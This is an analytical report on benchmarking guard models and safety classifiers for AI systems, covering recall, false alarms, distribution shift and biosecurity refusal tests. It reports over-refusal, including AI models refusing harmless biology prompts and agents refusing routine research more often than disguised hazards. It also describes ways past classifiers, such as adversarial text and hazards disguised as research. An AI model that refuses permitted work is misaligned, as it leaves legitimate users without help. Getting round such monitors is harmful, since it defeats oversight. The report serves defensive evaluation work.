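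Rankings differ between benchmarks. IBM's Granite Guardian came fifth by recall in this comparison, but *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, reports that versions of it held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an earlier independent leaderboard. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a software library of guard models, treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. The library also marks a score if the developer had trained the model on the dataset used in the test.

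### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Web text that another classifier rates as non-toxic is an odd substitute for innocent users' questions. A *contrast set* tests false alarms more directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts that it describes as lookalikes of the harmless ones. A classifier that only reacts to words like "kill" will do badly on the harmless prompts.

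The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used XSTest as one of three datasets in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison it ran in partnership with NVIDIA. The comparison includes several of NVIDIA's own guard models, although Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. The other datasets are WildGuardTest, with 1,699 usable prompts, some synthetic and some written by people, and ToxicChat, with 5,083 real prompts to a public chatbot. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, which is closer to real traffic than an even split but still far above the likely base rate for weapons questions.

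The headline score averages F1 across the three datasets with equal weight. This prevents ToxicChat from dominating, but one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The three F1 scores also aren't directly comparable, because flagging every prompt would score about 0.62 on XSTest and 0.13 on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this problem by also plotting recall against specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a model lets through. It concludes that no single guard model is best, because the consequences of misses and false alarms differ between, for example, a clinical tool and a social platform.

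By the rule of three, a model that flagged none of the contrast set's 250 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate as high as 1.2% on prompts of this kind. WildGuard may have an advantage on WildGuardTest because the Allen Institute for AI made both.

Artificial Analysis measured latency, the time a model takes to return its verdict, on 450 prompts sent one at a time. It discarded 20 warm-up requests for each model and ran all the models on similar hardware except OpenAI's moderation service, which it could reach only through OpenAI's own interface. Differences in speed between that service and the others may therefore have little to do with the classifiers. Because requests were sent one at a time, the test also doesn't show how the models would perform under heavy traffic. A separate index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests the refusals of main models,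 not the accuracy of guard models.

### Labels from written policies

If benchmarks disagree because each defines harm differently, one remedy is to build them from existing rules. To create *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a software agent to gather more than 150 policies, including the EU's AI Act, the conduct rules of social platforms and guidance from bar associations. A language model extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them. Other language models, chosen for their weak safety training, wrote examples that broke each rule. The researchers then paired each example with a harmless rewrite on the same topic. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items in eight domains, about half of them harmful.

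Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a rule. But some labels may be wrong, because they are based on what the researchers asked a model to write, and the model may not always have followed the request.

Recall varied enormously between domains, as these results for five of the 19 tested systems illustrate:

| | Social media messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
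|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3 billion) | 82% | 79% | 86% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 73% | 77% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 4% | 61% | 29% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 30% | 11% | 1% | 23% | 52% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 15% | 9% | 9% | 0.1% | 47% |

A classifier can score low without malfunctioning, because the test may cover rules it was not trained to enforce. Llama Guard 4 has its own list of hazards, and nothing in the test suggests that Meta trained it to enforce the AI Act. Still, a company that installed it for that purpose would get almost no protection, however well it had scored on ordinary violence. Across all the systems, average precision in the social media domain was 70% and average recall was 48%. Most of these guard models therefore err towards letting harmful content through, at least at their default settings.

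Kang and colleagues also found that small models sometimes beat larger ones from the same family. In one of their two examples, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485, against 0.423 for the 8-billion version. This gap reflects how F1 is calculated more than model size. The small model's recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain, and its precision works out at 48% to 50%, which is almost what a coin toss would produce on a test where half the examples are harmful. The larger model scored lower because it flagged much less, but about four in five of its flags in the social media domain were correct. The other example, in which a 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian narrowly beat a 5-billion one, does not have this problem.

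High recall on plain prompts did not guarantee resistance to attack. Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to harmful items that the five strongest systems had all flagged. WildGuard then labeled about 20% of these items safe, and the larger Granite Guardian labeled 93% safe. Granite Guardian had done slightly better than WildGuard on the unaltered cybersecurity items.

### Images, sound and video

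In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond text. They assembled 183,977 items, 78% of them harmful, from 37 sources and tested seven general-purpose models and eight guard models that accept several media. On one group of harmful requests, average recall was 86% for text, 89% for images and 90% for audio, but only 42% for video.

Recall varied just as widely between datasets. It averaged about 90% on JailbreakBench, a well-known public collection of attacks, but 41% and 43% on two less conventional collections. It was 39% on SIUO, a dataset in which a harmless text and a harmless image become dangerous only in combination. Individual models differed even more on one of the two less conventional attack collections, where four of the guard models caught essentially nothing and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash caught essentially everything.

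The benchmark's most useful test measures how often classifiers flag inputs that give them no reason to. Wang and colleagues replaced the content of some requests with filler text, blank images, silence or empty video. MultiGuard had the highest average recall on jailbreaks, 95%, but it also flagged 77% of these empty inputs, so its recall is poor evidence that it recognises jailbreaks. Several other models, including both versions of OmniGuard, flagged almost none of them.

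Training a general-purpose model to act as a guard had mixed effects. After such training, the average recall of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on jailbreaks rose from 68% to 89%. But when Wang and colleagues paired harmless images with instructions phrased like those in known attacks, the trained model flagged 47% of the pairs, up from 25% before training. Part of the gain in recall may come from familiarity with the benchmark, which supplied both the training examples and the test items, although the researchers kept the two sets separate.

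### From guard models to frontier classifiers

These benchmarks seldom include the classifiers that guard frontier models. A partial exception is OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which compares two guard models with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that also classifies text according to a written policy:

| | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | Internal test, accuracy |
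|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% | 43.6% |

The internal test is much harder because a model gets credit for a text only if it judges it correctly under several policies at once. The proprietary tool was clearly ahead on this test but barely distinguishable from the other models on the public datasets. Public benchmarks may therefore not reveal differences that matter to a developer with detailed rules.

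The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25% of harmful prompts in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 79.9%, which requires a recall of at least 66% even if every flag was correct. The two tests used different prompts, labels and policy instructions. If recall can change this much for one known model, a guard model's score is a very weak guide to the recall of an unseen classifier from another developer.

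A frontier developer's classifier may do better on its own subject than publicly available guard models do. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and a biology classifier has a much narrower task than a model that must also recognise insults and bad legal advice. A developer's classifier can also use more context, since an exchange classifier reads the answer as well as the prompt, while Artificial Analysis and Harsh and colleagues tested prompts alone. Context seems to help. In the code and cybersecurity domains of Poly-Guard, nearly all the guard models that Kang and colleagues compared had a higher F1 on conversations than on single statements or instructions.

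But the frontier classifier has to flag far fewer harmless prompts. Most of the guard models in the 14-model table flagged between a fifth and a half of the harmless prompts, while Anthropic reported flagging 0.05% of all traffic to one of its models. Recall at a false-positive rate of 31% doesn't indicate recall at a rate hundreds of times lower. To estimate that, testers would need tens of thousands of realistic harmless prompts and each model's underlying scores, so that they could set every model to the same low false-positive rate. They would also need harmful questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and prompts unlike those in public datasets, on which guard models are often less accurate.

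Tests of a company's public moderation service don't measure the safeguards on its frontier models. OpenAI's service caught 47% of Poly-Guard's harmful cybersecurity items, but it is a general content filter for developers to use in their own products. The cybersecurity safeguards around GPT-5.6 are a separate system with its own classifiers and rules.

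## Experiments with unfamiliar prompts and policies

Distribution shift can take several forms:

- *New topics.* A classifier trained on questions about cooking starts to receive questions about home brewing.
- *New wording or language.* A user asks a familiar cooking question in Welsh, or in the abbreviations of a text message.
- *New policies.* An airline decides that its chatbot must not offer refunds. *DynaGuard* (2025) gives this example, after a case in which Air Canada had to answer in law for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. The usual harm categories of guard models don't cover refunds.
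- *Deliberate adaptation.* A player whose nickname is rejected by a game's filter keeps changing it until the filter accepts one.

New topics and wording change the text a classifier has to judge, while a new policy can change the correct verdict even on familiar text. An attacker who adapts to the classifier looks for the inputs it judges worst, so average scores on unfamiliar data are a poor guide to how well it will stop that attacker. Training can adapt too. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, found that a guard model trained against an updated archive of attack strategies stopped more attacks than one trained against a fixed archive. But most researchers test with fixed sets of prompts, which measure the effect of new topics, wording and policies but not of attackers adapting.

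### New prompts for ten guard models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that public test data may have leaked into the guard models' training data, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

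The new set has only 145 prompts, and 75 of them use one of two framings, academic research or business. Young's margin of error of 8.2 points is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Even so, sampling error can't explain a fall of 57 points.

A change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains much of the fall in accuracy for some models. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags, doesn't depend on the mix. Young's totals give recall only as a range, because they don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

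| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall barely changed, so nearly all of the fall comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard got much worse at catching harmful prompts, missing about one in ten on the public set and about two in three on the new one. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was stable mainly because its performance was already poor. It caught half the harmful prompts in either set and classified only 66% of the harmless ones correctly.

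That model answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of giving a verdict, in 11.1% of its responses. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did the same in 13.6%. The effect of these errors depends on the surrounding software. If the software blocks everything except a clear "safe", such an answer only causes a false alarm.

The new prompts may also be harder. Most of them set a request in a plausible professional context, whereas the public examples that Young prints are openly harmful. Some of the labels are debatable too. Young's examples of borderline prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, which most people would want a chatbot to answer, and a customer's plea for a refund after the return period, which breaks a shop's rule rather than a general safety policy. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators, which shows that they shared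 a standard but not that the guard models had been trained on it.

Young concedes that the results can't prove leakage. A better test would use new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones. If recall on these stayed near 90%, leaked data would be an unlikely explanation. The new set includes ten directly dangerous requests, but ten are too few for this test.

Young also ran five of the models with seven different instruction templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, so a tester's choice of template can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. Young suggests that such stability may indicate good generalisation, but Qwen3Guard had the largest fall on new prompts.

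### Leaving one dataset out

Researchers who test a finished guard model rarely know everything it was trained on. If they train the classifier themselves, they can make sure that the test data is unfamiliar. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with activation probes on four openly available language models. The probes had to recognise harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing worked as follows:

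1. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related ones, leaving 17.
2. He set one dataset aside and trained a probe on the other 16.
3. The probe scored every prompt in the dataset it had never seen.
4. He repeated this with a fresh probe for each dataset, until every dataset had served once as the test.
5. He pooled the scores from all 17 rounds.

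The usual method, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets together and sets aside a random fifth of the prompts for testing. The classifier has not seen these prompts, but it has trained on others from the same sources.

Fomin compared the methods by *AUC*, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. The probe therefore put about one pair in 250 in the wrong order under cross-validation and about one in 11 with datasets left out. Across the four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

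The averages hide large differences between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of the AdvBench requests when that dataset was left out, but only 43% of those from HarmBench. It caught 99% of the prompt injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. A developer therefore can't assume that the probe for a new main model will generalise as the old one did.

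False-positive rates varied as much as miss rates. The Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 17% of the emails from the energy company Enron, which are often used in research. A developer who sets a threshold to meet a false-positive limit on familiar data may therefore exceed that limit many times over on another kind of text.

One likely cause is that probes learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label these prompts correctly by identifying their source. A separate classifier, trained on the same activations, identified the source dataset correctly for 89% of prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular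 datasets, AUC hardly changed. None of the seven standard remedies he tried raised accuracy on left-out data by more than 0.7 points.

Fomin's probes are simpler than the ones frontier developers use, so the gap may not be the same size in those developers' classifiers, but the same mechanism might affect them. For example, the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained could have learned to tell invented exchanges from ordinary conversations. Leave-one-dataset-out testing would help reveal this, but Fomin stresses that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

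The result also depends on what counts as a separate dataset. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a guard model that checks whether web agents follow written policies. When the researchers left out one of five domains at a time, accuracy fell only from about 93% to 90.8%. They take this as evidence that the model hadn't just learned quirks of the data. However, all five domains came from one benchmark, so any quirks they shared would have helped on the left-out domain too.

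### Three training sets and three test sets

Training on a single dataset is a harsher test than leaving one out. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained three versions of a guard model called ARBITER, each on a different dataset, and tested every version on all three. Before reaching a verdict, ARBITER writes a short case for reading the prompt as safe and another for reading it as unsafe, then compares them. The F1 scores were:

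| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ToxicChat | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Comparing scores within a column is more informative than comparing them across a row, because every version in a column faces the same prompts. The differences within a column therefore cannot be due to the test's difficulty or its share of harmful prompts. In each column, the version trained on matching data scored between 0.05 and 0.16 higher than the others.

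Similar falls in F1 can come from very different errors. On Aegis 2.0, the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 38% of the safe prompts, compared with 13% for the version trained on Aegis itself, but it missed fewer unsafe ones (8% compared with 14%). It was stricter, so a higher threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1. On WildGuardMix, the version trained on ToxicChat missed 36% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 14% for the version trained on WildGuardMix itself. Their false-positive rates were nearly equal, at 6.7% and 6.2%, so the ToxicChat version was worse at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

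ARBITER still generalised better than most of its rivals, beating every other model trained on the same data in five of the six unfamiliar combinations. But because of its reasoning, it needed 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a model that gave its verdict directly. That would be a serious drawback for a classifier that screens all traffic.

### When the policy changes

Many guard models accept a written policy as part of their instructions, so in principle a company can change the rules without retraining the model. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. They gave five guard models a general safety policy similar to those the models were trained on, and then a financial policy with categories such as market misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. For comparison,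 they gave the same tasks to the general-purpose models the guard models were made from.

| Guard model | F1, familiar policy | F1, financial policy | F1 of the general-purpose model, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

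On the financial policy, four of the five guard models did worse than the models they were built from. Both models in each pair judged the same prompts, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the gap. A difference in caution doesn't fully explain it either, because Llama Guard 3 8B had a recall of 55%, while its general-purpose counterpart reached 83% with almost the same precision. Training a model to be a guard seems to have made it less responsive to the policy it is given. Granite Guardian is a partial exception, since its F1 fell by only 0.02.

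Liu and colleagues' remedy, *Augmented Policy Training*, varies the policy during training. For some examples, they randomly deleted between one and five categories from the policy. For others, they had a language model rewrite the policy to prohibit a request it had previously allowed, and they changed the label to match. A guard model would get these examples wrong if it had only memorised which requests are bad, so it has to use the policy.

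The new method helped a Llama model much more than a Gemma model. The Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.71 on the financial policy with ordinary training and 0.83 with the new method, well above the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B. Duplicating the training data had lowered its score to 0.67, so the gain didn't come from a larger training set. The Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, improved from 0.75 to 0.80, but it had scored 0.81 before any guard training, so the method only reversed most of the damage from ordinary training. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests covering both familiar and unfamiliar categories, Gemma's recall was 57% with the new method, 64% with ordinary training and 74% with no guard training.

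The two repaired models still had difficulty naming the rule that a request breaks. On the financial policy, their F1 scores at this task were only 0.39 and 0.34, up from close to zero after ordinary training. The researchers had also used 800 other examples from the financial dataset to check their models during development, which may have made the results somewhat better than they would be on a completely unfamiliar policy.

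*LPG* (2026) also found that ShieldGemma and other guards tied to a fixed list of harms did much worse when the policies changed. *UniGuard* (2026) added examples with written policies to its model's training data. This raised the model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies, but brought only minor gains on two others. Frontier developers may be less exposed to this problem because they can retrain their classifiers whenever they change the rules, but the new training data still has to cover what the new rules forbid.

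### Predicting a guard model's errors

Privacy rules may prevent a developer's staff from reading live traffic to look for misses. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) investigated whether a second model, given a prompt and a guard model's verdict on it, could predict if the verdict was wrong. They gave the second model labelled examples from 12 datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set.

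The simplest strategy is to assume that the guard model is always right, which is correct as often as the guard model is. The best predictors used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples:

| Guard model | Guard model's accuracy | Best predictor's accuracy | Datasets on which that predictor helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
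| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The gains are large, but a verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong is the same as classifying the prompt as unsafe. The predictor is in effect a second classifier that is given the first one's answer. The 26-point gain over Granite Guardian may be mostly because GPT-5.4 is better at the task than a guard model with 2 billion parameters. The smaller gains over the two stronger guard models are consistent with this explanation.

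Faulkner and colleagues advise against averaging the predictions over all traffic to estimate the guard model's error rate without labels. They could obtain probabilities only from their smaller predictors, and on unfamiliar datasets even the best predictor's probabilities differed from the true frequencies by about 20 percentage points on average. Errors of that size would make an estimate of a miss rate of 1% or less useless.

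The scores are more useful for ranking verdicts. By keeping only those that a predictor rated most reliable, the researchers could retain between 24% and 36% of all verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. That rate is far too high for a safeguard against weapons, but a company could send the low-ranked verdicts to a stronger classifier. A second model might also find some of the well-disguised requests that reviewers miss when they sample traffic by the first classifier's score. This would work only if the two models make different mistakes, and Faulkner and colleagues found some datasets on which all their predictors failed.

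### A proof about three toxicity classifiers

All these experiments test a finite number of prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove that a classifier would flag every input in a region. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed only the last step of each. By then the classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers, which it scores as a linear probe would, with a weight for each number.

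The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. The box spans the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate, after a rotation that makes it fit more tightly. The lowest score in the box is easy to find because it occurs at the corner where coordinates with positive weights have their lowest values and those with negative weights have their highest. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box, and the classifier passes.

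None of the three passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. This proves that each box contains at least one point that the classifier would treat as harmless, but not that any text produces that point. Suppose someone draws a box around the heights and weights of a group of adults. One corner combines the greatest height with the lowest weight, and probably nobody has that body. The worst corner of a classifier's box combines the least favourable values of hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so it is even less likely to match a real input. The researchers also can't turn that point back into text to check.

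The classifiers also missed actual toxic texts, but ordinary testing was enough to find them. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts received very low scores. The Llama classifier's lowest was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. The large box encloses all 10,000 points, so one such text guarantees that the box will fail, and the proof adds no information. The same classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in a smaller test, but by the rule of three, that result was compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%.

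Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points. The share of the distribution above the threshold was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Yet in the smaller test, GPT-2 had been the worst at separating toxic from harmless texts and Llama the best. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how well the fitted shape matches the data. At a lower threshold of 0.13, BERT's figure rose to 100%, even though one of the toxic texts had scored only 0.07.

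## Tests with biological and chemical requests

The benchmarks and experiments above contain almost no questions about pathogens or toxins, although frontier developers have built their strictest classifiers for these subjects. Test questions are hard to collect because real malicious requests are rare and often disguised. Testers therefore have to write most of the harmful examples themselves, and they need specialists to make the requests realistic and to judge whether an answer would be dangerous.

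Experts don't always agree on the labels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company's policy may conflict with some experts' assessments, particularly on dual-use technology, because there is no full consensus among them. Legitimate research and weapons work share many methods. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology includes substantial help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same question.

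Dangerous and harmless prompts usually differ in topic and phrasing as well as in risk, so a classifier can score well on a test by detecting topic or phrasing rather than risk. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, addresses this with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set share the same task and differ only in risk, from benign to borderline to dual-use.

The finished test is also hazardous, since a list of the most dangerous questions would help someone who didn't know what to ask. So its publisher has to restrict access, which means most readers can't check whether the questions are labeled correctly.

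### Direct questions in three tiers

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, releases its benchmark only to AI developers and vetted researchers. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote them by hand, and each prompt had to win unanimous approval over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

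- *Catastrophe Avoidance* (249 prompts) covers narrow topics with the highest risk, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse these questions from all ordinary users.
- *Biomedical DURC* (149 prompts), short for dual-use research of concern, covers topics such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse the public but may answer vetted researchers.
- *Related Biology* (144 prompts) is harmless, and models should always answer. Sixty of the prompts come from themes close to the boundary, such as epidemiology and the history of weapons programmes. The other 84 cover ordinary subjects such as immunology.

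Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. They sent each prompt ten times through an API, the interface that programmers use, as a single question without tools or jailbreaks. If the API reported a block, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the answer contained the substance of what the prompt requested. The scores therefore reflect the combined effect of all the API's safeguards, including the main model's own refusals. A chat app with different filters could score differently.

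The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the prompts in the two risky tiers combined. Every open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) refused fewer than half of the risky prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 76.3% and 78.7%, respectively.

Marshall and colleagues list how many risky prompts the four strictest models answered in each theme. The rates below are calculated from that list because the researchers don't publish separate rates for the two risky tiers. A prompt counts as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten attempts.

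| | Catastrophe Avoidance, refused | Biomedical DURC, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 238 of 249 (95.6%) | 146 of 149 (98.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 232 of 249 (93.2%) | 146 of 149 (98.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 231 of 249 (92.8%) | 145 of 149 (97.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 230 of 249 (92.4%) | 144 of 149 (96.6%) |

All four models did slightly worse on the more dangerous tier. Most of the difference comes from one theme of 12 prompts, whose subject Marshall and colleagues keep secret. Claude Opus 4.8 answered ten of the 12, and 36 of the 52 models answered all 12. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot, but developers may have considered the topic and decided to allow it, in which case the result reflects a disagreement about labels. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the prompts.

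SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, attributes most wrongful refusals to judgment calls on borderline prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 harmless prompts, of which 23 were borderline. The other ten were among the 84 prompts on ordinary subjects, a false-positive rate of 12% (exact 95% interval roughly 6% to 21%). Claude Opus 4.7 refused seven of the 84, or 8%. Both rates are far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic reported flagging on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the figures are compatible because few users of a general chatbot ask about biology. A classifier could obstruct many biologists and still flag a tiny share of all traffic.

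BioTIER can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the main model, but a comparison of two Claude models offers some evidence. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the risky prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps within the Claude family to the stronger protections, including classifiers, that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. The two main models also differ, so the classifiers may not account for the whole gap.

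A refusal by one system doesn't prevent the user from trying another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts in at least four of ten attempts. Only ten prompts drew refusals from every model in at least seven attempts. However, Marshall and colleagues didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so some may have been useless. Several AI firms helped fund the development of the benchmark, but Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the prompts, the methods or the analysis.

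### The same models a few weeks later

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models with the same prompts and grading.

| | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

With 398 prompts and ten attempts at each, chance can't explain changes of 12 to 28 points. Google apparently added a filter around Gemini between May and July, since none of Gemini's refusals came from the API in May and almost all of them did in July. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered hardly changed, which suggests that the filter caused few new false alarms on questions of this kind. The reasons for the two declines are less certain, because an outsider can't tell whether a developer has changed a classifier, a threshold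 or the main model.

The repeat tests came five to seven weeks after the first ones, so they can't show how quickly the scores changed, though SecureBio describes them as changing "from one day to the next". The changes do make the ranking of the 52 models less reliable. Marshall and colleagues ran the first tests over 11 weeks, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between two models may partly reflect when each was tested.

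### Hazards hidden in research tasks

BioTIER's prompts ask for dangerous information directly, but a more cautious attacker might present the work as ordinary research. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues tested for such disguised requests in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (2026), using 46 fictional research tasks that conceal a hazard and 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies. They ran 16 configurations of AI agents, each combining a main model with the software that lets it use tools. The configurations refused between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard and between 7% and 74% of the routine ones. Many refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

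Refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks were closely correlated across models, at 0.91. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* takes this as evidence that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak support, because it would also appear if some models were stricter than others about everything. The higher refusal rates for routine tasks are better evidence, because those tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs.

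LatchBio sells data-analysis software to biologists, so its customers are among the people who lose when a classifier blocks legitimate research. This gives it a commercial interest in drawing attention to false alarms. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the company reports a test of classifiers without the rest of the system. It took 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones, pasted their data files into the prompt, and gave them to six publicly available guard models. Each model judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. LatchBio gives both error rates for three of the six:

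| Guard model | Hazardous tasks flagged (of 33) | Routine tasks flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) |

Only Llama Guard 4 flagged hazardous tasks at a higher rate than routine ones, but a model that flagged 47 of the 73 tasks at random would do at least as well about one time in 18. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of roughly 28%, but the figures in the table imply 52%.

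The categories that Llama Guard 4 assigned cast further doubt on its recall. Across the repeated runs, it applied its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times to routine research and only three times to hazardous tasks. It labelled most of its correct flags as code interpreter abuse, apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. This may also explain why it had the highest recall here but one of the lowest in the 14-model comparison by Harsh and colleagues.

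Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, produces a score instead of a verdict, so LatchBio could try every threshold. The strictest one caught 24% of the hazardous tasks and blocked more than half of the routine ones. The threshold with the highest overall accuracy flagged nothing, because most of the tasks were routine. Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41. LatchBio concludes that the model ranks the tasks backwards, but with so few tasks, 0.41 isn't clearly different from 0.5, the value for random scores. Either way, no threshold would have made Shieldstral useful on this test.

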